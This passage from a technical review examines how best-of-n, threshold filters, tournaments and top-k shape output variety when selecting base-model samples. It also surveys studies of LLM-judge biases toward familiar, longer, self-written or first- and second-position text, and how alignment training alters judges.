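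Gui and colleagues judge a rule by its win rate, the chance that its output scores higher than a fresh sample from the base model. For best-of-n this is n/(n + 1), because n + 1 independent samples are equally likely to be the best and best-of-n chooses from n of them. They find that soft selection on the percentile itself has the highest win rate possible at the same divergence, but it beats best-of-n by less than one percentage point. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and soft selection wins about 67.6%, calculated from their general formulas.

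Gui and colleagues first fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on preferred answers. On dialogue and summarisation, they then trained copies of it to imitate best-of-8, which selects the best of eight samples per prompt, and compared them with copies trained by DPO and a related method called IPO. At similar win rates, the DPO and IPO models changed more in other ways, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of a response. Having smaller side effects is an advantage of best-of-n as a training target, but Gui and colleagues measured those effects by divergence and length, neither of which shows how many different answers a model still produces.

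Win rate also ignores how much better the winner is. A score of 3 counts as a win over 2.9 just as it does over 1, so a measure based on win rate rewards best-of-n for small improvements that reduce variety. The near-optimality result doesn't hold for average score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n falls clearly short of the best average score possible at its divergence until n reaches about 50. Those figures give best-of-2 an average score of 0.145, while soft selection could reach about 0.174 at the same divergence. The top answer is rare but far better than the second, and a rule based on rank can't account for the size of that gap.

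Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with the threshold filter and found that best-of-n achieves a better win rate for a given divergence. They add that the filter raises the score more effectively for a given amount of computation. The example with scores of 1, 3 and 2.9 agrees on both points. Best-of-7 has almost the same divergence as the filter:

| Rule | Divergence | Win rate | Average score | Unusual answer's share | Samples used |
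|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter, cut-off 2.5 | 0.92 | 80% | 2.975 | 25% | 2.5 on average |
| Best-of-7 | 0.91 | 82% | 2.94 | 5% | 7 |

Best-of-7 has a win rate two points higher than the filter's, counting ties as half a win, mostly because it replaces the unusual good answer with the usual one. The filter has a higher average score, uses fewer samples and returns the unusual answer five times as often. Divergence barely distinguishes the two rules, so reporting only a pipeline's divergence from the base model reveals very little about how varied its outputs are. Gui and colleagues similarly warn that models with the same divergence can behave in radically different ways.

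The filter's advantage here depends on a well-placed cut-off. A cut-off of 2.95 would keep only the usual answer, and one of 0.5 would keep everything. Best-of-n needs no cut-off, which makes it easier to use when a judge's scores mean different things on different prompts.

### Tournaments and top-k

Some judges compare two answers more easily than they score one. A knockout tournament pairs off the candidates, keeps the preferred one from each pair and repeats until one remains. Eight candidates take seven comparisons. If the judge always prefers the answer with the higher underlying score, the tournament picks the same answer as best-of-8, and the unusual answer wins 4% of the time.

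A judge that sometimes varies its choice produces a softer result. Liu and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to relate preferences to scores, in which the chance that y₁ beats y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Under this model, the usual answer beats the unusual one in 52% of comparisons and the poor one in 88%. In a three-round knockout on the example, with each comparison decided independently, the usual answer wins 69% of the time, the unusual one 21% and the poor one 10%. Variation in the judge's choices helps the unusual answer, because a small difference in score now makes only a small difference to the chance of winning a comparison, but it also lets more poor answers win. Asking the judge each question several times and taking the majority would reduce both effects and bring the result closer to best-of-8.

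Top-k selection returns the k highest-scoring candidates in the pool, and is unrelated to the token-sampling rule of the same name. In the example, copies of the usual answer often fill the list. The unusual answer is in 57% of the pools of eight, but it reaches the top two in 17% of runs and the top three in 35%. A threshold filter that returned every survivor would include it whenever the pool contained it.

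In a large pool, top-k behaves like a threshold filter whose cut-off adjusts to pass a fixed share of candidates. In the example, if that share is 30% or less, the usual answer fills nearly every place on the shortlist, however many samples the base model provides. If the share is above 40%, poor answers start to appear because there aren't enough good ones to fill the list. A rule that scores the shortlist as a whole, rather than each candidate alone, can avoid filling it with duplicates.

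## What aligned judges reward besides quality

Selection rules take the judge's scores as given, and best-of-n can nearly eliminate a good answer that scores a tenth of a point lower, so it matters what that tenth of a point measures. Judges should mark down garbled and off-topic text, which is common in base-model pools. Because bad text also tends to be unusual, even a perfect judge would give unusual candidates lower scores on average. Showing bias therefore requires equally good answers that receive different scores, and researchers have varied greatly in how carefully they checked that the answers were equally good.

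### Familiar wording

One suspected bias is towards typical text. Typicality is how predictable a text is to a language model, measured by its average log-probability per token. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is exp(−typicality). A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was 1/10.

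Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this bias in Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two chat models. They had six open models judge the same pairs, presenting each pair in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. They grouped the pairs by the difference in the two answers' perplexity under the judge model, and compared the judge's choices with the human ones in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested afterwards.

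For those four judges, the lean was about as strong when neither answer was the judge's own. Each judge's own outputs are also more predictable to it than other models' outputs are. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, is fundamentally a preference for familiar text. If they are right, the bias in a selection pipeline would favour whichever base-model samples sound most like the judge, even though the judge wrote none of them.

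They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the eight judges they measured. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, is their bias score. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave only the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user and then gave a similar list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

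This experiment doesn't hold quality fixed, and a fair judge could get nearly the same bias score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and a person picks the better answer 90% of the time. People will prefer the other answer in 18% of pairs and be wrong in half of those. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with people 99% of the time when they chose GPT-4's answer and 50% of the time when they didn't, giving a bias score of 0.49. These rates are invented, but people did choose GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs behind the real score. The perplexity comparison has the same weakness. If the more predictable answer is usually the better one, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than a single voter will choose it more often than the voter does.

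People may favour familiar text too. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared people's ratings of 200 short stories with each story's perplexity under the base version of Llama-3-8B. Less predictable stories got slightly lower ratings on almost every quality, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. This comparison doesn't control for quality either, and a confusing story is both harder to predict and less effective.

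The typicality bias hypothesis is that people lean towards the more familiar of two equally good answers. If they do, even a slight lean could have a large effect. A reward model learns scores that reproduce how often people chose each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model described earlier, if people choose the familiar answer 52.5% of the time, it gets a score a tenth of a point higher. The reward model can't determine from those choices that the difference reflects familiarity and not quality. As in the earlier three-answer example, best-of-8 could then almost remove the other answer, even though people preferred it 47.5% of the time.

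A prompted judge could produce the same gap because of its own probabilities. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the judge would write the usual answer 90% of the time and the unusual one 3% of the time. Their log-probabilities differ by 3.4. If typicality has a weight of only 0.03 in the judge's score, the usual answer gains about 0.1 points. These figures are again illustrative, and nobody has measured the weight for a judge scoring a pool of base-model samples.

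### Self-preference when a program can check the answer

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided noisy human votes by asking judges questions whose answers can be checked automatically. Twelve aligned models both produced and judged the outputs. One set of tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with 5,685 tests in the version they used. For each program and each test, the judge had to say whether the program passed. Pombal and colleagues then counted how often the judge said a program had passed a test that it had actually failed. Every program was equally wrong on the tests it failed, so the comparison holds quality fixed on the point that the judge had to decide.

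| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 |

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it had by far the highest ratio, partly because it so rarely passed faulty code it hadn't written. Gemma's ratio was about 1, but only because it passed half of all faulty code, regardless of source.

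A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program. A plausible explanation is that the judge repeats the writer's mistake, rather than preferring its own style. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it the same way when it checks the program.

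A judge may miss errors in samples from a base model of the same family. For example, an Instruct model may miss errors that it and its base version both learned in pretraining. Pombal and colleagues didn't test base models, but they found that GPT-5 passed failing outputs from GPT-oss-120B, a model from the same family, about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet passed those from Claude Haiku 1.6 times as often. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2.

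They also tested the familiarity explanation for the nine judges whose probabilities they could read. They sorted all the outputs into quarters by perplexity under each judge and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 for the programming problems, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the self-preference there, although a quarter is a wide band and a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable ones within it. In the same quarter, the ratio was only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as using no commas. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

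The ratio differed more clearly according to whether the judge recognised its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written a given output. The ratio was 1.88 on programs that the judge correctly recognised and 0.72 on those it failed to recognise. A judge selecting from a base model's samples did not write any of them, but the result raises the possibility that it favours those it would mistake for its own.

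Self-preference was much weaker on IFEval, where only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Pombal and colleagues also had some of the judges compare two IFEval answers directly, which produced significantly more self-preference than scoring each answer separately. This is a reason to prefer separate scores to the knockout tournaments described earlier.

Pombal and colleagues measured the bias on HealthBench, where the criteria are subjective and no program can check the answers. They used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference, so their comparison controls for quality only as far as those verdicts are correct. GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points more out of 100 than its usual leniency would predict, while both Llama judges were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. The bias differs between judges, so a pipeline's designer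 would have to measure it for the one in use.

### Stories by people and by models

A judge that favours AI-written prose could underrate base-model samples, which can read more like the varied human text they imitate. Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories that people had posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each write 20 stories for other prompts from the same forum. A group of 115 people rated the stories for 11 qualities on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, did the same, scoring each quality in a separate conversation so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

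| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. People also rated them higher on average for every quality except surprise, but the difference was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration. Averaged over all the qualities, the AI stories led by 0.40 points with the judge and 0.14 with people (calculated from the published averages). The judge therefore seems to exaggerate people's slight preference for the AI stories.

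Comparing statistical significance sometimes overstates how much the judge and people differ. On overall creativity, the AI stories led by 0.10 in the judge's ratings and by 0.11 in people's. Only the lead in the judge's ratings was significant, because the judge gave nearly every story a 5 while people's ratings varied widely.

Tutone and colleagues didn't hold quality fixed. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and each story had only about two human ratings. Participants could also read the stories in Italian, the native language of 105 of them. Gemini had translated the human-written stories, so anyone reading in Italian was comparing AI-written stories with AI-translated ones. The translation may have hidden differences in style.

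The originality scores are more worrying for a selection pipeline. Tutone and colleagues used the judge's own probabilities to calculate each story's perplexity, a measure of how hard the text was for the judge to predict. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get lower scores on all 11 qualities, with moderate correlations for originality and novelty. The judge's surprise scores for the human-written stories were almost uncorrelated with people's scores (a rank correlation of 0.01). Asking this judge to reward originality would therefore be a poor way to find the unusual candidates in a base-model pool.

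The judge also gave every AI story a 5, the top score, on six qualities, including creativity. Under best-of-n, such ties would preserve variety, as rounded scores did in the earlier example, but wouldn't help find the best story. Human-written stories got a wider range of scores, and base-model samples might too, but the judge would then select against whatever had lowered their scores.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 60 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair were written from the same premise, one by a model trained for step-by-step reasoning (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other by a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). All four are aligned models. Seven students chose between the stories in each pair, and 55.2% of their votes went to the reasoning model. A group of language-model judges gave the reasoning model's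 story the higher average score in 59 of the 60 pairs.

Votes and averages aren't directly comparable, because an average can consistently show a small difference that individual votes obscure. But that can't easily explain the DeepSeek pairs. The judges favoured R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, while only 42.9% of the students' votes went to R1, though the students' preference for V3 was too small to be statistically clear. The researchers had chosen these judges because their scores correlated fairly well (0.64) with people's average ratings of an earlier set of stories, which differed more in quality. So a judge can agree reasonably well with people across a wide range of stories and still lean strongly and consistently one way when choosing between two good ones.

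### Length and detail

Judges also reward more visible qualities, such as length and elaboration. Wataoka and colleagues cite earlier work that found a preference for longer answers. Tutone and colleagues found that the judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores more closely than its scores for any other quality, and had no correlation with its surprise scores. People's creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. In the comparison of reasoning models, the judges' preference was partly related to sentence length.

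Length also affected the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues measured on programming problems. The self-preference ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. They suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. If so, a long answer could gain an advantage because the judge misses its faults.

A preference for length would be a particular problem for base-model samples that stop early. Longer answers can be better, though. An answer about visiting the Grand Canyon is more useful if it includes advice about the heat. Comparing candidates only with others of similar length would reduce the bias, but it would also prevent the judge from rewarding that kind of detail.

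### Choosing among equally good answers

Once a filter has removed the poor candidates, the judge has to distinguish between answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 per item, to test this. Of these, 18,750 were ratings from 1 to 5 of individual responses, with 15 responses to each of 50 prompts. The other 12,500 were comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, with ten pairs per prompt.

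Jiang and colleagues compared the human ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four prompted judges, including GPT-4o. They also used perplexity under 56 language models as a score. They then recalculated the correlations for two kinds of subset:

- **Similar quality.** For individual responses, they removed those with unusually high or low ratings. Their rule dropped anything more than k times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) beyond that middle half, with k between 0.5 and 3. For pairs, they kept the 60% to 95% that the most people considered similar in quality.
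- **High disagreement.** For individual responses, they kept the 2% to 16% with the most widely spread ratings, measured by entropy. For pairs, they kept the 60% to 95% on which people were most divided.

The fall in agreement mentioned earlier appeared in both kinds of subset, for perplexity, reward models and prompted judges. Other ways of choosing the subsets gave the same result. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as poor calibration. In their view, people value several answers about equally, but reward models score them differently, so training puts too much weight on one of them.

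The similar-quality test comes closer to holding quality fixed than the story studies do, but a fall in correlation doesn't show that the judge has become any less accurate. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. If the true quality has a standard deviation of s and the error has one of e, the correlation between score and quality is

s / √(s² + e²)

When the spread in quality (s) equals the size of the judge's errors (e), the correlation is 0.71. If the subset has half that spread, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the judge's errors are the same size. The high-disagreement subset may have a similar problem, because responses that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle. The similar-quality subset of individual responses also consists mostly of middling ones, while a selector has to choose among the best.

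A selector's ranking of similar answers will contain a lot of error, and the effect on variety depends on the kind of error. Suppose a filter leaves three usual answers for every unusual one, as in the earlier example, and all are equally good. If the errors are random, best-of-8 returns the unusual answer 25% of the time, the same as its share of the surviving pool. If the judge always scores the usual answer slightly higher, best-of-8 returns the unusual one only when all eight candidates are unusual, which happens about 0.0015% of the time. You can't tell these cases apart from the judge's correlation with human ratings.

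A direct test would compare the judge scores of more and less familiar answers that humans rated equally. Jiang and colleagues have the necessary data, since they collected human ratings, judge scores and perplexities for the same responses. Their published comparison correlates each type of score with the human ratings separately, so it doesn't show whether familiarity raises judge scores at equal human ratings. The responses were also language models' answers to open-ended requests and weren't drawn specifically from a base-model pool, where familiarity could vary more.

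### Good candidates that reward models miss

A reward model can also fail because it wasn't trained to value what the user wants. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied writing meant to match a particular person, such as a headline in a journalist's style or an answer suited to the user's interests. For each prompt, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct information from the user's history and sampled 64 candidates. They measured each candidate's fit by its word overlap with the text the user had actually written, using the standard ROUGE-L measure.

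An ideal selector with access to this measure kept finding better matches as the pool grew to 64 samples. Four general-purpose reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, found few of these matches, even though they were given the same user information. The best of the four captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers to questions, it never did better than a single sample.

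These figures probably overstate how many well-suited candidates the reward models missed, because the ideal selector benefits from chance overlaps in wording. If every candidate suited the user equally well and the 64 scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the highest would still be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The same candidate scored highest on both ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, in only 12% to 37% of pools, depending on the dataset. Ma and colleagues didn't ask any users which candidate they preferred.

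Some of the missed value seems to be real. Ma and colleagues trained a ranking model with about 3 million parameters to predict ROUGE-L from the generator's internal representations of the prompt, the user and the candidate. It beat all four general reward models on every dataset, and its choices also scored higher than theirs on BLEU, a metric not used in its training. When they trained the best of the reward models on the same data, it did better still. The original reward model was therefore large enough for the task but had been trained to reward something else.

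Ma and colleagues didn't measure quality separately from fit, so the study doesn't strictly control for quality. But all the candidates came from one aligned model with the same prompt, and Ma and colleagues describe the pools as fluent and on topic. The low scores for well-suited candidates therefore probably don't mainly reflect the rejection of incoherent text. The result also doesn't show a preference for typical answers, because a selector that chose at random would miss good matches too.

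The same problem would be harder with a pool of base-model samples. The pool would probably contain a wider range of styles, and so perhaps a closer match for an unusual user, but also far more text that suits nobody. A general reward model with a low cut-off could help remove that text. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a selector trained on the particular user's preferences, or the user, should then make the final choice.

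## How alignment training changes a model as a judge

The studies in the last section tested fully trained judges, so they can't show whether alignment training created a judge's preferences or whether its base model already had them. If alignment training teaches a model both to write predictable text and to favor it, an aligned judge will pick the samples from a base-model pool that most resemble its own writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this by having the models from every training stage of two model families both write short stories and judge them.

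### Seven checkpoints as writers and judges

The models in both families have 7 billion parameters, and their developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. The four OLMo-2 checkpoints are the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO, and a final one after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The three Zephyr checkpoints are the base model (Mistral-7B), a supervised fine-tuned version, and a final DPO version.

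Each checkpoint wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". Every checkpoint received the prompts as text to complete, with the same sampling settings and a limit of 220 tokens. Eleven OLMo-2 outputs were empty, which left 1,389 stories.

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable a story was by running it through another language model, the reader. Their surprise score is the story's typicality under the reader (its average log-probability per token) with the sign reversed, so a lower score means a more predictable story. The reader's input always included the writing prompt before the story. Without the prompt, the opening words of any story are hard to predict, which makes short texts look more surprising than they are. One OLMo-2 output, the single word "Silence", scored 6.2 without the prompt, about three times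 the average for a base-model story.

Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories labelled A and B, followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and compared the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They used this method instead of asking for a written verdict because base models often don't answer questions. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any fixed preference for one position. In a second version they replaced "creative" with "better", so their code produced "The more better response is Response". All the main results for "better" use that wording.

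A model that can't judge at all still gives probabilities to A and B, so each judge first took a competence check. The check used 60 pairs, each containing an intact story and the same words in random order. A judge passed if it preferred the intact story at least 80% of the time. All seven judges passed when asked which story was better.

In the main test, each judge compared 200 pairs, 20 per prompt. Both stories came from the other family, and they always came from different stages of it, such as a base story and a DPO story. Nik Khah and Bahreini then fitted the judge's probability of choosing the first story, p, to

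p = a + b × (difference in surprise score) + c × (difference in log length)

The number b measures how the judge responds to predictability when the two stories are equally long. It is negative if the judge favours the more predictable story.

### The writing became more predictable

Nik Khah and Bahreini scored the stories with models from two families. They used the base model of the other family, which shared no training with the writer, to test whether the stories had become predictable in general. They used the writer's own family to test whether training had made the writer's style more familiar to the writer itself. For this second test, they subtracted each story's surprise score under the family's base model from its score under the final model, so a negative number means the story is more familiar to the final model.

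| Writer | Surprise to the other family's base model | Final model's surprise minus base model's, own family |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 supervised | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| Zephyr supervised | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

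The drop for Zephyr's supervised version corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. Measured by an outside model, nearly all the change in both families came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which *The One-Word Census* also places most of the convergence. DPO made the stories considerably more predictable to the family's own final model, but not to outside models.

Part of that familiarity is an artefact, because a model assigns high probability to its own samples and the final model wrote the last set of stories. But the OLMo-2 supervised and DPO stories fall in the same order, even though neither of the models scoring them wrote them. Another part comes from a style that aligned models share. Familiarity scores from the two families' trained models correlated at 0.68 on OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 on Zephyr's. After Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the other family's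 scores, about two thirds of the spread between stages remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr. An aligned model's probabilities could therefore lead it to favour its own family's prose.

### The judges' preference barely changed

The next table shows how strongly each judge preferred the more predictable story when asked which of two was better. The scores are calculated from the published values of b for a pair with an average difference in predictability. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 3 means the judge would choose the more predictable story with a probability of 53% instead of 50%.

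| Judge | Lean towards the more predictable story, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 2.3 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| OLMo-2 supervised | 1.9 | −0.4 to 4.4 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 2.6 | −1.2 to 6.4 |
| OLMo-2 final | 2.8 | −1.2 to 7.2 |
| Zephyr base | −0.8 | −2.0 to 0.3 |
| Zephyr supervised | −0.8 | −2.6 to 0.7 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | −2.5 | −6.6 to 1.0 |

OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories grew by about half a point between the base model and the final one, while Zephyr's shifted towards less predictable stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini recalculated the surprise scores with a different reader, Zephyr's DPO judge instead shifted towards predictable stories, but only by about half a point. No trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable story grew by as much as one point.

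Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty around those estimates. To get an upper bound, Nik Khah and Bahreini resampled the prompts 5,000 times, recalculated the growth each time and took the value that 95% of the results fell below. The bound was at most 2.7 points for a pair with an average difference in predictability. For a pair at the 90th percentile of that difference, it was 4.9 points for OLMo-2's judges and 4.3 for Zephyr's. They calculated the bound only after seeing the main results and warn that resampling so few prompts may make it too low.

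The bound covers only the preference that training added. OLMo-2's base model already preferred predictable stories, and its interval is the only one in the table that excludes zero. The final judge's total preference could be as large as 7 points on an average pair, and best-of-n can magnify a preference of any size if it is consistent enough.

A more basic limitation is that every pair mixed stories from two stages, whereas a selection pipeline draws all its candidates from one model at one stage. Later stages write more predictable stories, so it is hard to tell whether a judge prefers predictable writing or prefers the later stage's writing for some other reason. Adjusting for stage changed b for OLMo-2's final judge from −0.069 to +0.011. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore don't claim that any judge favors or disfavors predictable writing, only that they didn't detect the predicted growth.

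The competence check was also easy. A judge that can recognise scrambled text may still be poor at choosing between two proper stories, and if it chooses partly at random, it will show little preference for anything. A stronger judge could prefer predictable writing even if these small judges are too inconsistent to show that preference.

### Predictability and quality would not separate

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to separate predictability from training stage by building better pairs of stories. They needed both stories in a pair to come from the same model at the same stage, with similar length and quality, and to differ only in how predictable they were. They gave Zephyr's final model twelve prompts and let it finish its stories. They then tried three ways of producing the less predictable story in each pair.

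Asking the model for unpredictable writing didn't work. When told to write a response to which it would give a probability below 10%, it produced something less predictable than an ordinary story in only 11 of 29 pairs. The researchers suggest that the model wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and last calls, which may be what a reader model would predict.

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 worked in 19 of 20 pairs and increased the surprise score by 0.77 on average. Choosing ordinary stories that already differed gave a smaller gap of 0.18. Picking the pairs with the widest gaps exaggerates the gap, so half of each story's tokens were used to choose the pairs and the other half to measure the gap.

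Before showing any of these pairs to a judge, the two researchers read four pairs from each of the two methods that had worked. Without knowing which story was which, they scored each one from 1 to 5 for being coherent, complete and on topic. They had decided in advance that each less predictable story must score at least 3, with a median of at least 4 for each method. The high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the ordinary stories paired with them all scored 5. In the high-temperature story that scored 2, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The naturally less predictable stories scored 4.5, 1, 2 and 4. Both sets failed, so the researchers didn't show either to a judge.

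In six of the eight pairs, the researchers judged the more predictable story both better and more creative, so a judge that made the same choices could be right. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and four of them were the most extreme available, but they show why a correlation between a judge's scores and predictability is weak evidence of bias.

The faulty sentences weren't usually the most surprising ones either. In the three stories with broken logic, Nik Khah and Bahreini marked seven sentences that contradicted the rest, and only one was in the most surprising quarter of its story. The surprising sentences tended to be openings and odd premises, such as a clock that "blinked 12:00 in neon red". A program that removed the most surprising text from a base-model pool would have discarded the premises and kept most of the contradictions. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest settling the question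 with a stronger writer, or with human-written stories and human ratings.

### Why "more creative" is a bad question

Training had a much larger effect on how the judges handled the word "creative". The table shows how often each judge preferred an intact story to the same story with its words in random order.

| Judge | Asked which is "better" | Asked which is "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
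| OLMo-2 supervised | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr supervised | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 98% | 40% |

Both base models passed with either word, but every trained judge failed with "creative". OLMo-2's trained judges and Zephyr's DPO judge mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's supervised judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put 99% of its next-token probability on the two letters, so the answer format doesn't explain the failure. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model treats "creative" as "unusual", which would favor scrambled text.

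As a test of whether the format was responsible, the question was put in each model's normal chat layout. This made little difference, but changing the word fixed the problem in both judges tested. Both also passed when the check was repeated with the grammatical wording of "better".

On pairs of real stories, the "creative" judges still gave varied answers, some sensible. Zephyr's supervised judge gave a probability of 87% to a finished story about a silver pitcher over a base-model story that repeated its prompt and stopped at "I wish". But on another prompt it gave 88% to a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153". Relying on such a judge is riskier when all the candidates come from a base model, because garbled ones are common and could win on originality.

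Much larger models may have a related weakness. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report, describes tests by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate sentences out of ten for literary quality. He started with a plain description of a man walking down a street in the rain and replaced its words with increasingly obscure ones. The models consistently rated near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" above plainer versions, even with reasoning turned on. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and it tested impressive vocabulary rather than scrambled word order, but it suggests that using a larger model isn't enough to make up for a vague criterion.

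Giving the judge a definition of creativity may not fix this either. Tutone and colleagues gave theirs a short one, and its scores still followed elaboration more than surprise. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that showing a judge one or two examples of creative and uncreative work didn't help, but asking it to describe strengths and weaknesses before scoring did.

A model can judge consistently and still disagree with people. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares a model's choices with people's on 30 pairs of texts. The model agreed with people about which text followed the instructions better in 63% of pairs, but about which was better creative writing in only 40%. Yet when the researchers swapped the order of the texts, its verdicts on creative quality were more stable than its verdicts on instruction-following.

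A selection pipeline needs the word less than a creative-writing benchmark does, because the base model supplies the unusual ideas. The judge's job is to remove the bad answers, so it can be asked for the better one. Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge that "better" is also ambiguous, because a judge may take it to mean polish. Whatever the wording, testing a judge on sixty scrambled pairs is an easy way to find out whether it can use it.

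### Length, position and stories for the wrong prompt

Training also strengthened the judges' response to length. Under the "better" criterion, with natural logarithms, the published coefficients imply that doubling a story's length made Zephyr's base judge about 5 percentage points more likely to choose it and the final judge about 12 points more likely. OLMo-2's judges preferred shorter stories, and the penalty for doubling the length grew from about 5 points to 11. Under "creative", training increased the preference for longer stories in both families. These effects are hard to interpret because the 220-token limit cut off the longest stories, so a judge that marks down unfinished stories would appear to dislike length.

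Preference data may be one reason aligned models favor verbose, structured answers when they act as judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and prompted judges chose the more verbose answer in 60% of its tests and the more structured one in 90%. The paper traces such biases to features of the data used to train reward models.

The order of the stories also mattered more after training. Under "creative", the average gap between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of order generally shrinks as models get larger and when they reason before answering, but it tested questions with a correct answer, not comparisons of quality. Order still affects some recent judges. In tests on summaries, *BayesJudge*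 (2026) records 908 verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 that depended on the order, and 794 of them favored whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts. A pipeline can average the results from both orders, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did, or avoid the problem by scoring each candidate separately.

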